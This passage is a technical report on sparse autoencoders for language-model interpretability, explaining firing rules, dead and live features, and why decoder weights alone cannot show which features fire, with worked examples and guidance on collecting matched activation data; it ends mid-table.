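# Separating live from dead features in sparse autoencoders with matched activation data

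## Background: features, firing and active support

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, use SAEs mostly on language models. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than the vector has dimensions, so the concepts are stored as overlapping directions. SAEs are meant to separate those directions.

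Write x for an activation vector of d numbers and n for the number of features in the SAE, where n is larger than d. In notation close to that of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the whole computation is

z = s(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x_hat = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned bias b from the input. The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and the product of row j with the centred input, plus an offset for that feature, is the feature's pre-activation: a single score. The activation function s then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the sparse code z. The second line is the decoder. Column j of W_dec is the decoder direction of feature j, written v_j below, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its code value:

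x_hat = b + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + … + z_n v_n

Training adjusts all the weights so that x_hat, the reconstruction, is close to x while only a few code values are nonzero. For example, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses activation vectors of 512 numbers from Pythia-70m, a small open language model. Its SAEs had 8,192 features, and in the sparsest setting 64 of them fired on each token.

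So a feature has two halves. The encoder row and offset govern when it fires and how strongly, and the decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction when it does. (Many papers say "latent" for the same unit.)

### Which features fire

Four activation functions are in common use, and they differ in what a pre-activation has to do to survive.

ReLU replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a feature fires whenever its pre-activation is above zero. During training, a penalty on the size of the code values keeps the number of firing features down. But when a feature's concept is absent, its pre-activation can be low but still positive. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy case. ReLU lets these false positives through, and lowering the encoder's offset to remove them also shrinks the code values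 on inputs where the feature should fire.

JumpReLU gives each feature j its own learned threshold θ_j. A pre-activation p above the threshold passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. The function is p·H(p − θ_j), where H is the step function that equals one for positive arguments and zero for negative ones.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues use, keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. Whether a feature fires therefore depends on the other features' pre-activations as well as its own, so a pre-activation of 0.4 may be enough on one token and too small on the next. The formula doesn't require the k kept values to be positive, but in practice they nearly always are, and Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU to set any negative ones to zero.

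BatchTopK applies the same budget to a whole batch. For B inputs, it keeps the B × k largest scores, regardless of how many come from each input. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one SAE trained this way fired a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, they replace the batch rule with one global threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest positive code value in each batch over a number of batches. Otherwise, an input's code would depend on the other inputs in its batch.

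A released SAE comes with its activation function already chosen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Gemma Scope suites, for Google's Gemma models, use JumpReLU and that Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, uses TopK. The SAEs released with *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) for Alibaba's Qwen models also use TopK, with k set to 50 or 100.

### Active support, firing rate and the live set

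Take a dataset D of activation vectors and a firing rule. The plainest rule is that feature j fires on x when its code value z_j(x) is above zero. The active support of feature j is then the set of inputs on which it fires,

S_j(D) = {x in D : z_j(x) > 0}

and its firing rate is the size of that set divided by the size of D. Choose a firing floor m, a minimum number of firings. The live set is

L(D) = {j : S_j(D) has at least m members}

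A feature is dead on D when S_j(D) is empty, and rare when it fires on only a small fraction of the inputs. Whether a rare feature counts as live depends on the floor. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) treats features as dense when they fire on more than a tenth of tokens.

Definitions in the literature do not always include the D in these expressions. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) defines a dead feature as one that never activates on any input, which no finite dataset can establish. Two other papers use definitions that can be measured. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) counts the features that never fire on a held-out set of 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls a feature dead when its firing rate on the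 evaluation data falls below a threshold, so its dead features may include some that fire occasionally.

This made-up example has five inputs and four features. The entries are pre-activations, with firings in bold. The firing rule is a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 for every feature.

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Features that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | **2.1** | **0.9** | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1, 2 |
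| x2 | **1.8** | **1.2** | −0.7 | −0.2 | 1, 2 |
| x3 | **2.4** | −0.3 | **1.5** | 0.1 | 1, 3 |
| x4 | **1.9** | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| x5 | **2.2** | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Active support | all five | x1, x2 | x3 | empty | |
| Firing rate | 5/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | |
| Label | dense | ordinary | rare | dead | |

With a floor of one firing, the live set is features 1, 2 and 3. With a floor of two, feature 3 drops out. (Five inputs are of course far too few for such labels to mean much, and a feature that fires on two tokens in five would count as dense in a real SAE.)

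Feature 4's pre-activation is positive on three of the five inputs but never reaches 0.5. It would therefore fire three times under plain ReLU and never under a threshold of 0.5. BatchTopK with k = 2, applied to all five inputs as one batch, would keep the ten largest scores in the table, and feature 4 would fire on x1 and x4. Under TopK with k = 2, it would fire only on x4, where its score of 0.4 is larger than feature 2's 0.2. Any report that a feature is dead should therefore include the firing rule as well as the data.

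The firing rates in the table add up to 8/5, which is also the average number of features that fire per input. The two figures are always equal, because both count the same firings and divide by the size of D. In a TopK SAE, this means that when fewer features are live, each must fire more often on average. In one of Lim and colleagues' SAEs, 97.3% of the features cleared the firing floor at k = 64, but at k = 256 only 21.4% did, or about 1,750 of 8,192. Those 1,750 must fill almost all of the 256 places on every token, so each fires on about 15% of tokens on average, and the typical live feature in that SAE is dense or close to it.

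Dense features seem to reflect something in the model itself, so density alone is not a sign of failure. Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what remained learned far fewer dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense features had no such effect. Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others track its part of speech or the model's uncertainty about the next token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that features that fire very often were harder to interpret than the rest, though these made up under 0.06% of an SAE with about 131,000 features. Dense features fire often enough to pass any sensible floor, so they belong to the live set however they are interpreted.

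### Other meanings of "support"

In mathematics, the support of a function or vector is the set of places where it is nonzero. An SAE's code values form a grid of inputs by features, so "support" can have more than one meaning, and papers differ in which one they use.

Each column of the table shows which inputs a feature fires on. These inputs are the feature's active support, as defined above. Zhang and Wang use "support" in the same sense when they compare two features. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, they found a feature that fires on "they" and another that fires on "he" and "she". The decoder directions are close, with a cosine similarity of 0.76 (identical directions would have a similarity of 1), but the supports had no token in common on fresh text.

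Each row gives the set of features active on one input, which is {1, 3} for x3. Mendoza-Smith calls this set the "support", following compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers mostly-zero vectors from a small number of measurements. In that field, recovering the support means finding which entries of the code are non-zero. In the same paper, Mendoza-Smith also uses "support" for the coordinates at which a decoder column is non-zero, which is unrelated to firing.

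Finally, one can collect every feature that fires anywhere in the dataset. *Qwen-Scope* defines this set as the union of the active features over all samples in a benchmark and calls it the benchmark's feature footprint. It reads the code only at the last token of each sample, so the footprint omits features that fire only on earlier tokens. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, seem to mean the dataset-wide set when they write that separating out dead features "needs matched activation data to define the active support". If a single firing is enough to count a feature as live, this set is the live set. This report uses "active support" only for the inputs on which one feature fires, and calls the dataset-wide set the "live set".

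### What "matched" means

Activation data match an SAE when they come from the model and layer for which it was trained, with the same preprocessing, and are collected on a suitable, stated corpus. Each SAE in *Qwen-Scope* belongs to one layer of one model, which is the base version for six of the seven models and the instruction-tuned version for Qwen3.5-27B. Layers of the same model usually have activation vectors of the same length, so an encoder will process a vector from the wrong layer without an error and return a code that looks normal. The active supports computed from such codes describe nothing of interest.

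Preprocessing is easier to overlook, but it can change which features fire. Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation vector the mean of its own entries, then scale the result to length one before passing it to the encoder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens. The Qwen Team filters out activations of very large norm but does not give the exact threshold, so others can only approximate that step. Simon and colleagues point out that a pre-activation splits into a constant part, which comes from the average activation vector, and a part that varies with the input. Adding a constant offset to the data, or removing one, therefore shifts a feature's pre-activation by the same amount on every input, and a large enough shift makes the feature fire on every input or on none.

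Matched data concern the inputs fed to a single SAE. They have little to do with *matching features*, a common phrase in the same literature for finding which features of two SAEs correspond. Lim and colleagues pair features from training runs with different random seeds when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies one-to-one pairings of encoder and of decoder directions between an SAE trained on the full data and one trained on less. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares features by decoder direction, by the inputs on which they fire together and by their effect on the model's output, and proves that the first two kinds of similarity can vary independently.

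### Why the live set matters

The live set is the part of the dictionary that the SAE uses on D. If z_j(x) is zero for every x in D, the term z_j v_j in the decoder's sum is always zero, so deleting feature j changes no reconstruction on D. Under TopK, the deletion also leaves the other features' activations on D unchanged, because a feature that never ranks among the k largest never displaces another.

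The share of features that could be deleted varies widely. Gao and colleagues report that 7% of features are dead in their largest SAE, which has 16 million. Using the same configuration for both models, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead features on the language model GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They note that at a death rate of 70%, a dictionary of 32,000 features can represent at most 9,600 concepts. A dictionary's stated size can therefore be more than three times the number of features in use. If a feature must fire more than once to count as live, the deletion argument holds only approximately, because a feature below that floor still contributes on the few inputs where it fires.

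## Why the decoder matrix cannot show which features are live

Whether a feature fires depends only on the encoder and the activation function, so no calculation on the decoder matrix alone can determine which features are live. Two small constructions prove this. The first changes the set of live features while keeping the decoder fixed, and the second changes the decoder while keeping the SAE's output fixed.

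### One decoder, many live sets

If feature j of an SAE fires on a dataset D, we can make a copy of the SAE in which it doesn't by changing one number. We lower the encoder's offset for feature j to minus one million. D contains finitely many activation vectors, so the encoder row's product with them has a largest value. For any realistic activations, that value is far below one million, so feature j never fires on D in the copy.

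The two SAEs have the same decoder matrix, but feature j is live in one and dead in the other. A procedure that takes only W_dec as input must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

The edit also works in reverse, since a large positive offset makes a feature fire on every input. Under ReLU and JumpReLU each feature fires independently of the others, so anyone can switch any subset on or off in this way. One decoder matrix with n columns is therefore compatible with all 2^n possible live sets. (TopK narrows the choice a little, because features compete for k places on every input, but a low enough offset still silences any given feature as long as k others remain.)

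Ordinary training can produce the same situation as hand-edited offsets. For one input, the gradient of the squared reconstruction error with respect to v_j is −2 z_j (x − x_hat), which is zero whenever z_j is zero. Unless training includes an extra loss to revive silent features, a feature that fires through most of training and then stops will therefore keep roughly the direction it had learned by then, so its column will still look like that of a live feature.

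A trained decoder may still contain hints about which features are live. For instance, a column that has barely moved from its random starting point suggests that its feature died early. But such hints depend on the training recipe, so researchers need to check them against activation data before relying on them.

Examining the encoder weights as well settles only the extreme cases. A feature whose encoder row is zero and whose offset is negative is dead on any data. For any other feature, some vector x would push the pre-activation above zero, or above the JumpReLU threshold. Whether the model ever produces such a vector depends on the model and its input text.

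Papers on SAEs often use "identifiability" for a different problem, which is whether activation data determine the directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that accurate reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between sets of directions that account for the same data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on infinite data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. Here the dictionary is given, and we want to know which of its features are live. Even if every training run returned the same matrix, it would not contain the offsets or the inputs.

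### Adding a direction that never fires

The decoder matrix can change while the live set stays the same. Suppose we append one feature to an SAE, with an encoder row of zeros, an offset of −1 and any unit vector u as its decoder direction. Its pre-activation is −1 on every input, so ReLU and JumpReLU both set it to zero. TopK would select the new feature only on an input where fewer than k of the other features have pre-activations above −1. The ReLU that follows would then set it to zero, as it would have done with the negative pre-activation that the new feature displaced.

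Adding a feature that is zero on every input, with any decoder vector u, adds only the term 0·u to the decoder's sum. x_hat therefore stays the same for every input, just as it does when a dead feature is deleted. Any number of features can be added this way.

The matrix, however, does change. It has one more column, and W_dec W_decᵀ gains the term u uᵀ, so at least one singular value grows. The largest cosine between two columns may rise and cannot fall. Leverage, a statistic that measures how much of a direction the other directions fail to cover, changes too. For W = W_dec, the leverage of feature j is

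h_j = v_jᵀ (W Wᵀ)⁺ v_j

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when the columns span the whole space. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when no combination of the other columns reproduces v_j, and it is close to 0 when the others can reproduce v_j with small coefficients. (The smallest possible sum of squared coefficients is h_j/(1 − h_j).) The leverages of all the columns add up to the rank of W, which in a typical SAE is d. That total doesn't grow once the columns span the space, so any further column takes its share from the existing ones.

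A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the live directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then W Wᵀ is the identity matrix, both leverages are 1 and the cosine between the directions is 0. Now append a dead feature with the direction (1, 1)/√2. The matrix W Wᵀ becomes

[1.5 0.5; 0.5 1.5], with inverse [0.75 −0.25; −0.25 0.75]

(a semicolon separates the rows), and the leverages follow from the definition:

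| | Leverage of (1, 0), live | Leverage of (0, 1), live | Leverage of (1, 1)/√2, dead | Sum | Largest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live features only | 1 | 1 | none | 2 | 0 |
| With the dead feature | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 |

The SAE still reconstructs every input from two perpendicular directions, but an analyst who sees only the three columns would conclude that the first two features each overlap heavily with a third.

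The general rule comes from the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for the inverse of a matrix after the addition of one term such as u uᵀ. Suppose that Σ = W Wᵀ is invertible, and write ℓ for uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u. After the addition, the dead feature has leverage ℓ/(1 + ℓ), and each existing feature has

h_j − (v_jᵀ Σ⁻¹ u)² / (1 + ℓ)

So a dead column never raises a live feature's leverage, and lowers it unless v_jᵀ Σ⁻¹ u is zero. In the example, ℓ is 1 and each live feature's leverage falls by 0.5/2 = 0.25.

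### Measurements on released decoders

This matters for published results because some researchers analyze only the decoder, which takes little compute. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, by Borobia and colleagues, is a careful example that acknowledges the problem.

Their subject is linear readout: estimating how strongly a feature is present by taking the inner product of the activation vector with a fixed readout vector. With more features than dimensions the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so each readout also picks up contributions from other features. This is called cross-talk. If every readout is scaled to respond with exactly 1 to its own feature, the mean squared cross-talk can never be smaller than

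(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

This lower bound is the "floor" of the title. Some earlier work treated closeness to the floor as evidence that training finds an efficient arrangement of directions. Borobia and colleagues show that, for the best linear readout of a given decoder, the ratio of its cross-talk to the floor is

R = d / (n(n − d)) × (1/h_1 + 1/h_2 + … + 1/h_n − n)

R measures only how uneven the leverages are. It equals 1 exactly when they are all the same, and it grows as they become less even. Random matrices have almost even leverages, and seven generated in the same shapes as the real decoders had R between 1.0000 and 1.0005. A value close to 1 is therefore not evidence of learning. A matrix made of several copies of one set of perpendicular directions also has R = 1 exactly, although no readout could distinguish one copy from another.

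They then computed R for 40 released matrices from five model families. Of these, 24 are SAE decoders and 16 are output matrices of feed-forward layers in LFM2.5-350M, a small hybrid language model. All 40 had a higher R than a random matrix of the same shape, with values from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The highest value came from an SAE for layer 17 of Qwen3-8B.

Borobia and colleagues tested whether SAE training produces uneven leverage regardless of the data. They used two sets of SAEs that the research group EleutherAI had released for the same ten layers of SmolLM2-135M. One set was trained on the real model and the other on a randomly initialised copy, with the same recipe and text. R ranged from 1.0105 to 1.1351 for the real model and from 1.0038 to 1.0065 for the random copy. They conclude that the excess reflects what the model has learned.

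None of this required activations, and each matrix took seconds. The calculation needed a convention for column length, since leverage depends on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that one can lengthen a decoder column and shrink the corresponding code value by the same factor without changing their product. Scaling every column to length one removes this ambiguity but leaves the dead columns in place. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that a dead column shifts the leverage of the other features "while changing nothing the model computes". Two SAEs that behave identically can therefore receive different scores. They add that resolving this would take matched activation data, which their method is designed not to need.

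Dead columns can nearly double R without changing the SAE's output. Suppose we add 98 dead columns to the same live directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If 49 of them copy each live direction, all the leverages are 1/50 and R is 1. If all 98 copy (1, 0), that direction and its copies each have a leverage of 1/99, (0, 1) has a leverage of 1, and R is 1.98.

Real dictionaries are less extreme, but the direction of the error is just as hard to guess. If many dead columns stayed near their random starting points, they would pull R towards 1, where random matrices lie. If the dead columns clustered in a few directions, they could raise R.

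Dead columns could affect even the SmolLM2 comparison, which is the study's best evidence. The two sets of SAEs were trained with the same recipe, but they can still have different death rates, as Simon and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 with AlphaFold3 shows. The gap in R appears in all ten layers, so haphazard differences in death rate are unlikely to explain it. The rates could differ systematically, though, because in every pair one model is trained and the other is not. Counting firings in both sets would show whether they do.

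Dead features could more easily distort the result on dictionary width. For three SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160m, with 4,084, 32,768 and 65,536 features, R was 1.0674, 1.0749 and 1.0734. Borobia and colleagues infer that width has little effect on how well a linear reader can use the dictionary. They also warn that the widest dictionaries are the most likely to contain dead columns, so R could stay nearly constant even if there were a real change among the live features. The TopK SAEs in their earlier work had no dead features, but those had only eight times as many features as dimensions, while the widest Pythia dictionary has 85 times as many.

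### Overlap between features that never fire together

Many decoder-only analyses begin with the Gram matrix W_decᵀ W_dec, whose entries are the inner products v_i·v_j between decoder directions. If the columns have unit length, these are cosines. Researchers usually take a large entry to mean that the two features interfere.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only to the extent that the data bring it into play. They define the effective interference of two features as

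I_ij = (v_i·v_j) × E[z_i z_j]

where E is the average over the data. The second factor is the share of inputs on which both features fire, multiplied by the average product of their code values on those inputs. If two features never fire together, their effective interference is zero even if their directions nearly coincide. A dead feature never fires together with anything. In the two-dimensional example, the overlap of 0.71 with the dead direction has an effective interference of exactly zero, yet the Gram matrix gives it the same standing as an overlap between two busy features.

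Overlap can even rise while effective interference falls. Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 features, on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. In versions whose encoder rows had to equal their decoder directions, the total squared overlap between directions rose during training, while the total squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Someone tracking only the Gram matrix would have thought that interference was increasing.

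The Gram matrix is also symmetric, whereas the influence of one feature on another's firing is not. To see why, write w_i for the encoder row of feature i, and r for the residual x − x_hat, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Substituting x = x_hat + r into the formula for the pre-activation p_i gives

p_i = (w_i·v_1) z_1 + … + (w_i·v_n) z_n + w_i·r + offset_i

Each firing feature j thus contributes (w_i·v_j) z_j to feature i's score. This encoder–decoder cross-talk depends on feature i's encoder row and feature j's decoder direction, so swapping i and j gives a different number.

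The decoder directions v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. With the encoder rows w_1 = (1, −0.75) and w_2 = (0, 1.25), each feature responds with 1 to its own direction and with 0 to the other's. If w_2 equals v_2 instead, feature 1 contributes to feature 2's score with weight 0.6, while feature 2 still contributes nothing to feature 1's. The decoder's Gram matrix is the same in both cases.

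Trained SAEs show the same separation. In SAEs whose encoder was free to differ from the decoder, Costa and Tolooshams found that pairs of features that often fire strongly together tended to have positively aligned decoder directions, but their encoder–decoder cross-talk stayed close to zero. So even for live features, the decoder's Gram matrix is a poor guide to what happens inside the encoder.

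Encoder–decoder cross-talk is computed from weights alone, so it does not show which features are live either. The formula for p_i also contains the code values and the residual, which exist only once there is an input, and an offset that can silence the feature whatever the other terms are. For the same reasons, the cosine between a feature's encoder row and its own decoder direction cannot replace activation data.

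### Near-perfect matches that never fire

Researchers also use decoder directions to argue that an SAE has found a particular concept. They take a direction in activation space that is known or believed to represent the concept, find the closest decoder direction, and count the concept as recovered if the cosine similarity is high enough. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether the closest feature fires when the concept is present.

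Bal used a toy model in which the right answer is known. Its inputs have 32 components, each of which is zero with probability 0.95 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. (Bal calls these components features, but they are called "concepts" here to distinguish them from the SAE's features.) The model compresses the 32 concepts into 8 numbers and is trained to reconstruct them, with more weight on some concepts than on others. After training, it represented 22 concepts well and dropped the other 10.

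Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the 8-number activation vectors and examined two of them. One, with k = 4, recovered all 22 concepts at the usual threshold of at least 0.90 absolute cosine. The other, with k = 13, was deliberately poor and had a recovery rate of 0.11. For each concept, Bal generated 500 inputs in which only that concept was present and measured the fired fraction, which is the share of those inputs on which the closest SAE feature had a nonzero code value.

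For 17 of the 22 concepts, the closest feature in the poor SAE never fired. In the good SAE, this happened for 2 of the 22, and both of those features had cosines above 0.9999.

The abstract misdescribes the figure of 17. Bal writes there that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar in the degraded SAE are inert in this way. The 77% is 17 out of 22, but the 22 include every closest match, whether or not it passes the bar. A recovery rate of 0.11 corresponds to only two or three of the 22 concepts, so most of the 17 silent matches must have been below the bar. Bal identifies just one above it, at a cosine of 0.92. It is unsurprising that a feature does not fire for a concept it matches poorly.

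Bal later retrained and re-examined both SAEs with a pipeline that gives the same result on every run, and this time counted only matches that pass the bar:

| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Degraded SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but closest feature never fires | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Cosines of the silent matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |

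These are the numbers to cite. They are much lower than 77%, but they are clearer evidence that a high cosine does not show a feature is live, since three of the five silent matches have a cosine above 0.999. The degraded SAE seems to have been quite different the second time, as it recovered 18 concepts instead of two or three. Bal attributes the changed counts to training converging to different weights, though the recovery rate had varied by only about 0.06 across the three original seeds. The re-audit used one seed per SAE, so its percentages do not estimate a general rate.

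All five silent matches have the same cause. When two concepts rarely occur together, the toy model can store them in opposite directions along one line, which Bal calls an antipodal pair. Concepts 1 and 8 are one such pair, and their directions have a cosine of −0.9998. In the good SAE, feature 78 points along concept 1, and it fired on every input that contained concept 1 alone. Concept 8 pushes the activation vector the opposite way, so it gives feature 78 a negative pre-activation, which the ReLU sets to zero. Because the recovery measure ignores the sign of the cosine, it counts feature 78 as a match for both concepts.

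Feature 78 is not dead. D_c is the set of inputs that contain concept c. Bal's fired fraction is the firing rate on D_c, and for feature 78 it is 0 on D_8 and 1 on D_1. Each feature behind the five silent matches is also the closest match for the other concept in its pair, and it fires for that concept. Bal measured inactivity for one concept, which a count of dead features would not have detected.

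It is less clear whether the SAE lacks a feature for concept 8, because Bal checked only the closest direction for each concept. The audit would have missed a second feature that points the right way with a cosine of, say, 0.99, because feature 78 is closer at 0.9997. There is some reason to expect such a feature, because *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that ReLU and TopK permit only positive code values, so a dictionary needs two opposite columns to cover both ends of a line. Keeping the sign of the cosine when searching for the closest direction would show whether the good SAE has such a column.

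Bal also set feature 78 to zero, which had no effect on the toy model's output for concept 8 because the feature was already zero on those inputs. Forcing it to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, raised the output for concept 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A decoder direction can thus be effective for changing a model's output even when the feature's activation does not indicate whether the concept is present.

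Bal also ran a small test on a real language model, using a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, such as astronomy, beekeeping and law, Bal wrote eight prompts that contain the concept and eight that don't. Each concept's direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token. These directions are much rougher than those in the toy model, so Bal lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only 7 of the 83 concepts passed, and for 1 of those 7 the closest feature never fired.

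One in seven is 14%, but an exact 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 58%. "Never fired" means only that the feature did not fire on the last token of any of eight prompts, and it may well fire on other text. A single decoder direction was also the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that many of the estimated concept directions were poor. The result shows that the problem can occur in a real SAE, but gives almost no information about how common it is.

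### What the decoder does show

Some facts about an SAE do follow from the decoder alone. They concern what the features would do if they fired.

A feature whose decoder column is zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, however often it fires. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, such a feature can be deleted without checking any data. Under TopK, deleting it can change the reconstruction, because the feature may have been taking one of the k places from a useful one. Zero columns are uncommon because most training recipes keep the columns at length one.

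Identical columns are just as easy to detect. If v_i = v_j, the reconstruction depends only on the sum z_i + z_j, so you can't tell from it which feature fired. The two features may still fire on entirely different inputs, as Zhang and Wang's pronoun features did despite their similar directions, so identical columns don't make either feature dead or redundant as a detector. Opposite columns need to be handled separately, because leverage and absolute cosine treat v and −v as duplicates even though, with positive code values, the two features move the reconstruction in opposite directions.

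The decoder also gives the immediate effect of an intervention. Raising the code value of feature j by c adds c·v_j to the reconstruction, even if the encoder never activates that feature. Researchers can therefore use a dead feature's direction for steering, which means pushing a model's activations along chosen directions, but they can't cite that direction as evidence that the model uses the concept.

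Finally, the columns limit what the SAE can reconstruct. Every reconstruction equals the bias b plus a combination of the columns, so if the columns span fewer than d dimensions, the SAE cannot reach part of the activation space on any dataset. Positive code values tighten the limit. For example, with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE can reach only the quarter of the plane above and to the right of b. But even if the columns span all d dimensions, several of those dimensions may depend on dead features. The rank of the live columns, like their leverages and cosines, is unknown until someone counts how often each feature fires.

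## Collecting activation data that match the autoencoder

To count firings, an analyst runs text through the language model, reads the activation vectors at one point inside it, and passes them to the SAE's encoder. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the model checkpoint, the layer and the hook point (the exact place in the layer where the code reads the vector).
2. Reproduce the centring and scaling used in the SAE's training.
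3. Set the context length and decide which special tokens to leave out.
4. Choose the corpus.
5. Run the encoder on a small sample, and compare the reconstruction error and the mean number of active features with the published values.
6. Run the encoder on the whole corpus and store the counts.

Mistakes in the first three steps rarely cause an error message. They usually produce a plausible but wrong list of live features.

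### Checkpoint, layer and hook point

The most common checkpoint (saved set of model weights) mismatch is to use an instruction-tuned model with an SAE trained on its base version. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Llama Scope* by running about 4,000 chat histories through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applying SAEs trained on the base model. Except in the last layer, they saw no significant rise in active features per token, or in the harm to the model's predictions when reconstructions replaced the original activations.

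In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found much the same for Gemma 2 9B when they judged by the model's predictions. The base-model SAEs did less well on the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than predicting the average.

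So base-model SAEs are usable on chat models, but these figures are averages over all features. Different features can fire even if the number firing per token stays the same, so the set of live features may differ between the base and tuned models.

Collecting activations from a compressed checkpoint is another risk. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) sorts live features into five groups by firing rate and measures how many in each group survive when some of the model's weights are removed. In 11 of 17 conditions, the more rarely a group's features fired, the better they survived. Because the damage varies with firing rate, a pruned model is a poor substitute for the original.

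A simpler error is to collect activations from the wrong layer because numbering conventions differ. Lieberum and colleagues count layers from zero, while *Qwen-Scope* numbers the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B from 1 to 36. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar vectors and an off-by-one error can be hard to spot. Between distant layers, the set of live features can change completely. Simon and colleagues used the same SAE configuration across layers of the protein model ESM3 and found over 80% of features dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

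Activations can be read from several places within a layer. Llama Scope has separate SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the output of the MLP (the layer's feed-forward part). All of these vectors have 4,096 entries, so the encoder will accept the wrong one without an error. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs take the output of the attention heads before the last linear map, and its MLP SAEs take the output after a normalization step. Reading on the wrong side of either operation changes the vector's content or scale, which should produce a high FVU.

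### Centring and scaling

Activation vectors differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers, so many training recipes multiply them by a fixed factor S. Lieberum and colleagues choose S to make the mean squared length 1, and He and colleagues choose it to make the average length √d. Both groups then fold the factor into the weights after training. For a ReLU encoder with weights W and offsets b_enc, this uses the identity

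ReLU(S·Wx + b_enc) / S = ReLU(Wx + b_enc/S)

Folding the scale factor S into the autoencoder lets users feed in raw activation vectors. The same features fire as before because S is positive. If the autoencoder uses JumpReLU, its threshold must be divided by S along with the offset. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) folds in a mean and a standard deviation in the same way.

The analyst needs to know whether a release has already folded its input scaling into the encoder weights, because scaling twice is as wrong as not scaling at all. Suppose training multiplied inputs by S = 0.1, the offset is −0.5, and the raw product w·x is 2 for some input. In training, the pre-activation was 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the feature was silent. Feeding the raw vector to the unfolded encoder gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the feature fires. If S is above 1, omitting the scaling can instead silence features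 that should be live.

Such an error changes the mean number of active features under ReLU or JumpReLU. Under TopK, that number stays at k, but the error changes how much the offsets affect the ranking, so different features become active.

For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Gao and colleagues centre each activation vector and scale it by its own length. The scale differs between vectors, so it can't be built into fixed weights, and every user has to repeat both steps on every vector. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also subtracts the decoder bias before encoding when it evaluates these SAEs. Gemma Scope's encoder already includes that subtraction, so repeating it there would be a mistake. Leaving the mean in the activations can also make features look dead, as a later section explains.

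### Special tokens and context length

Language models often produce massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest in a few entries of the vector at a few tokens. The first token of a sequence is the usual place. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tracks them through the share of variance that lies along the first principal component, the single direction in which the vectors vary most. With sequences of up to 128 tokens, the shares were:

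| Model | All tokens | Without position zero | Without position zero or special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
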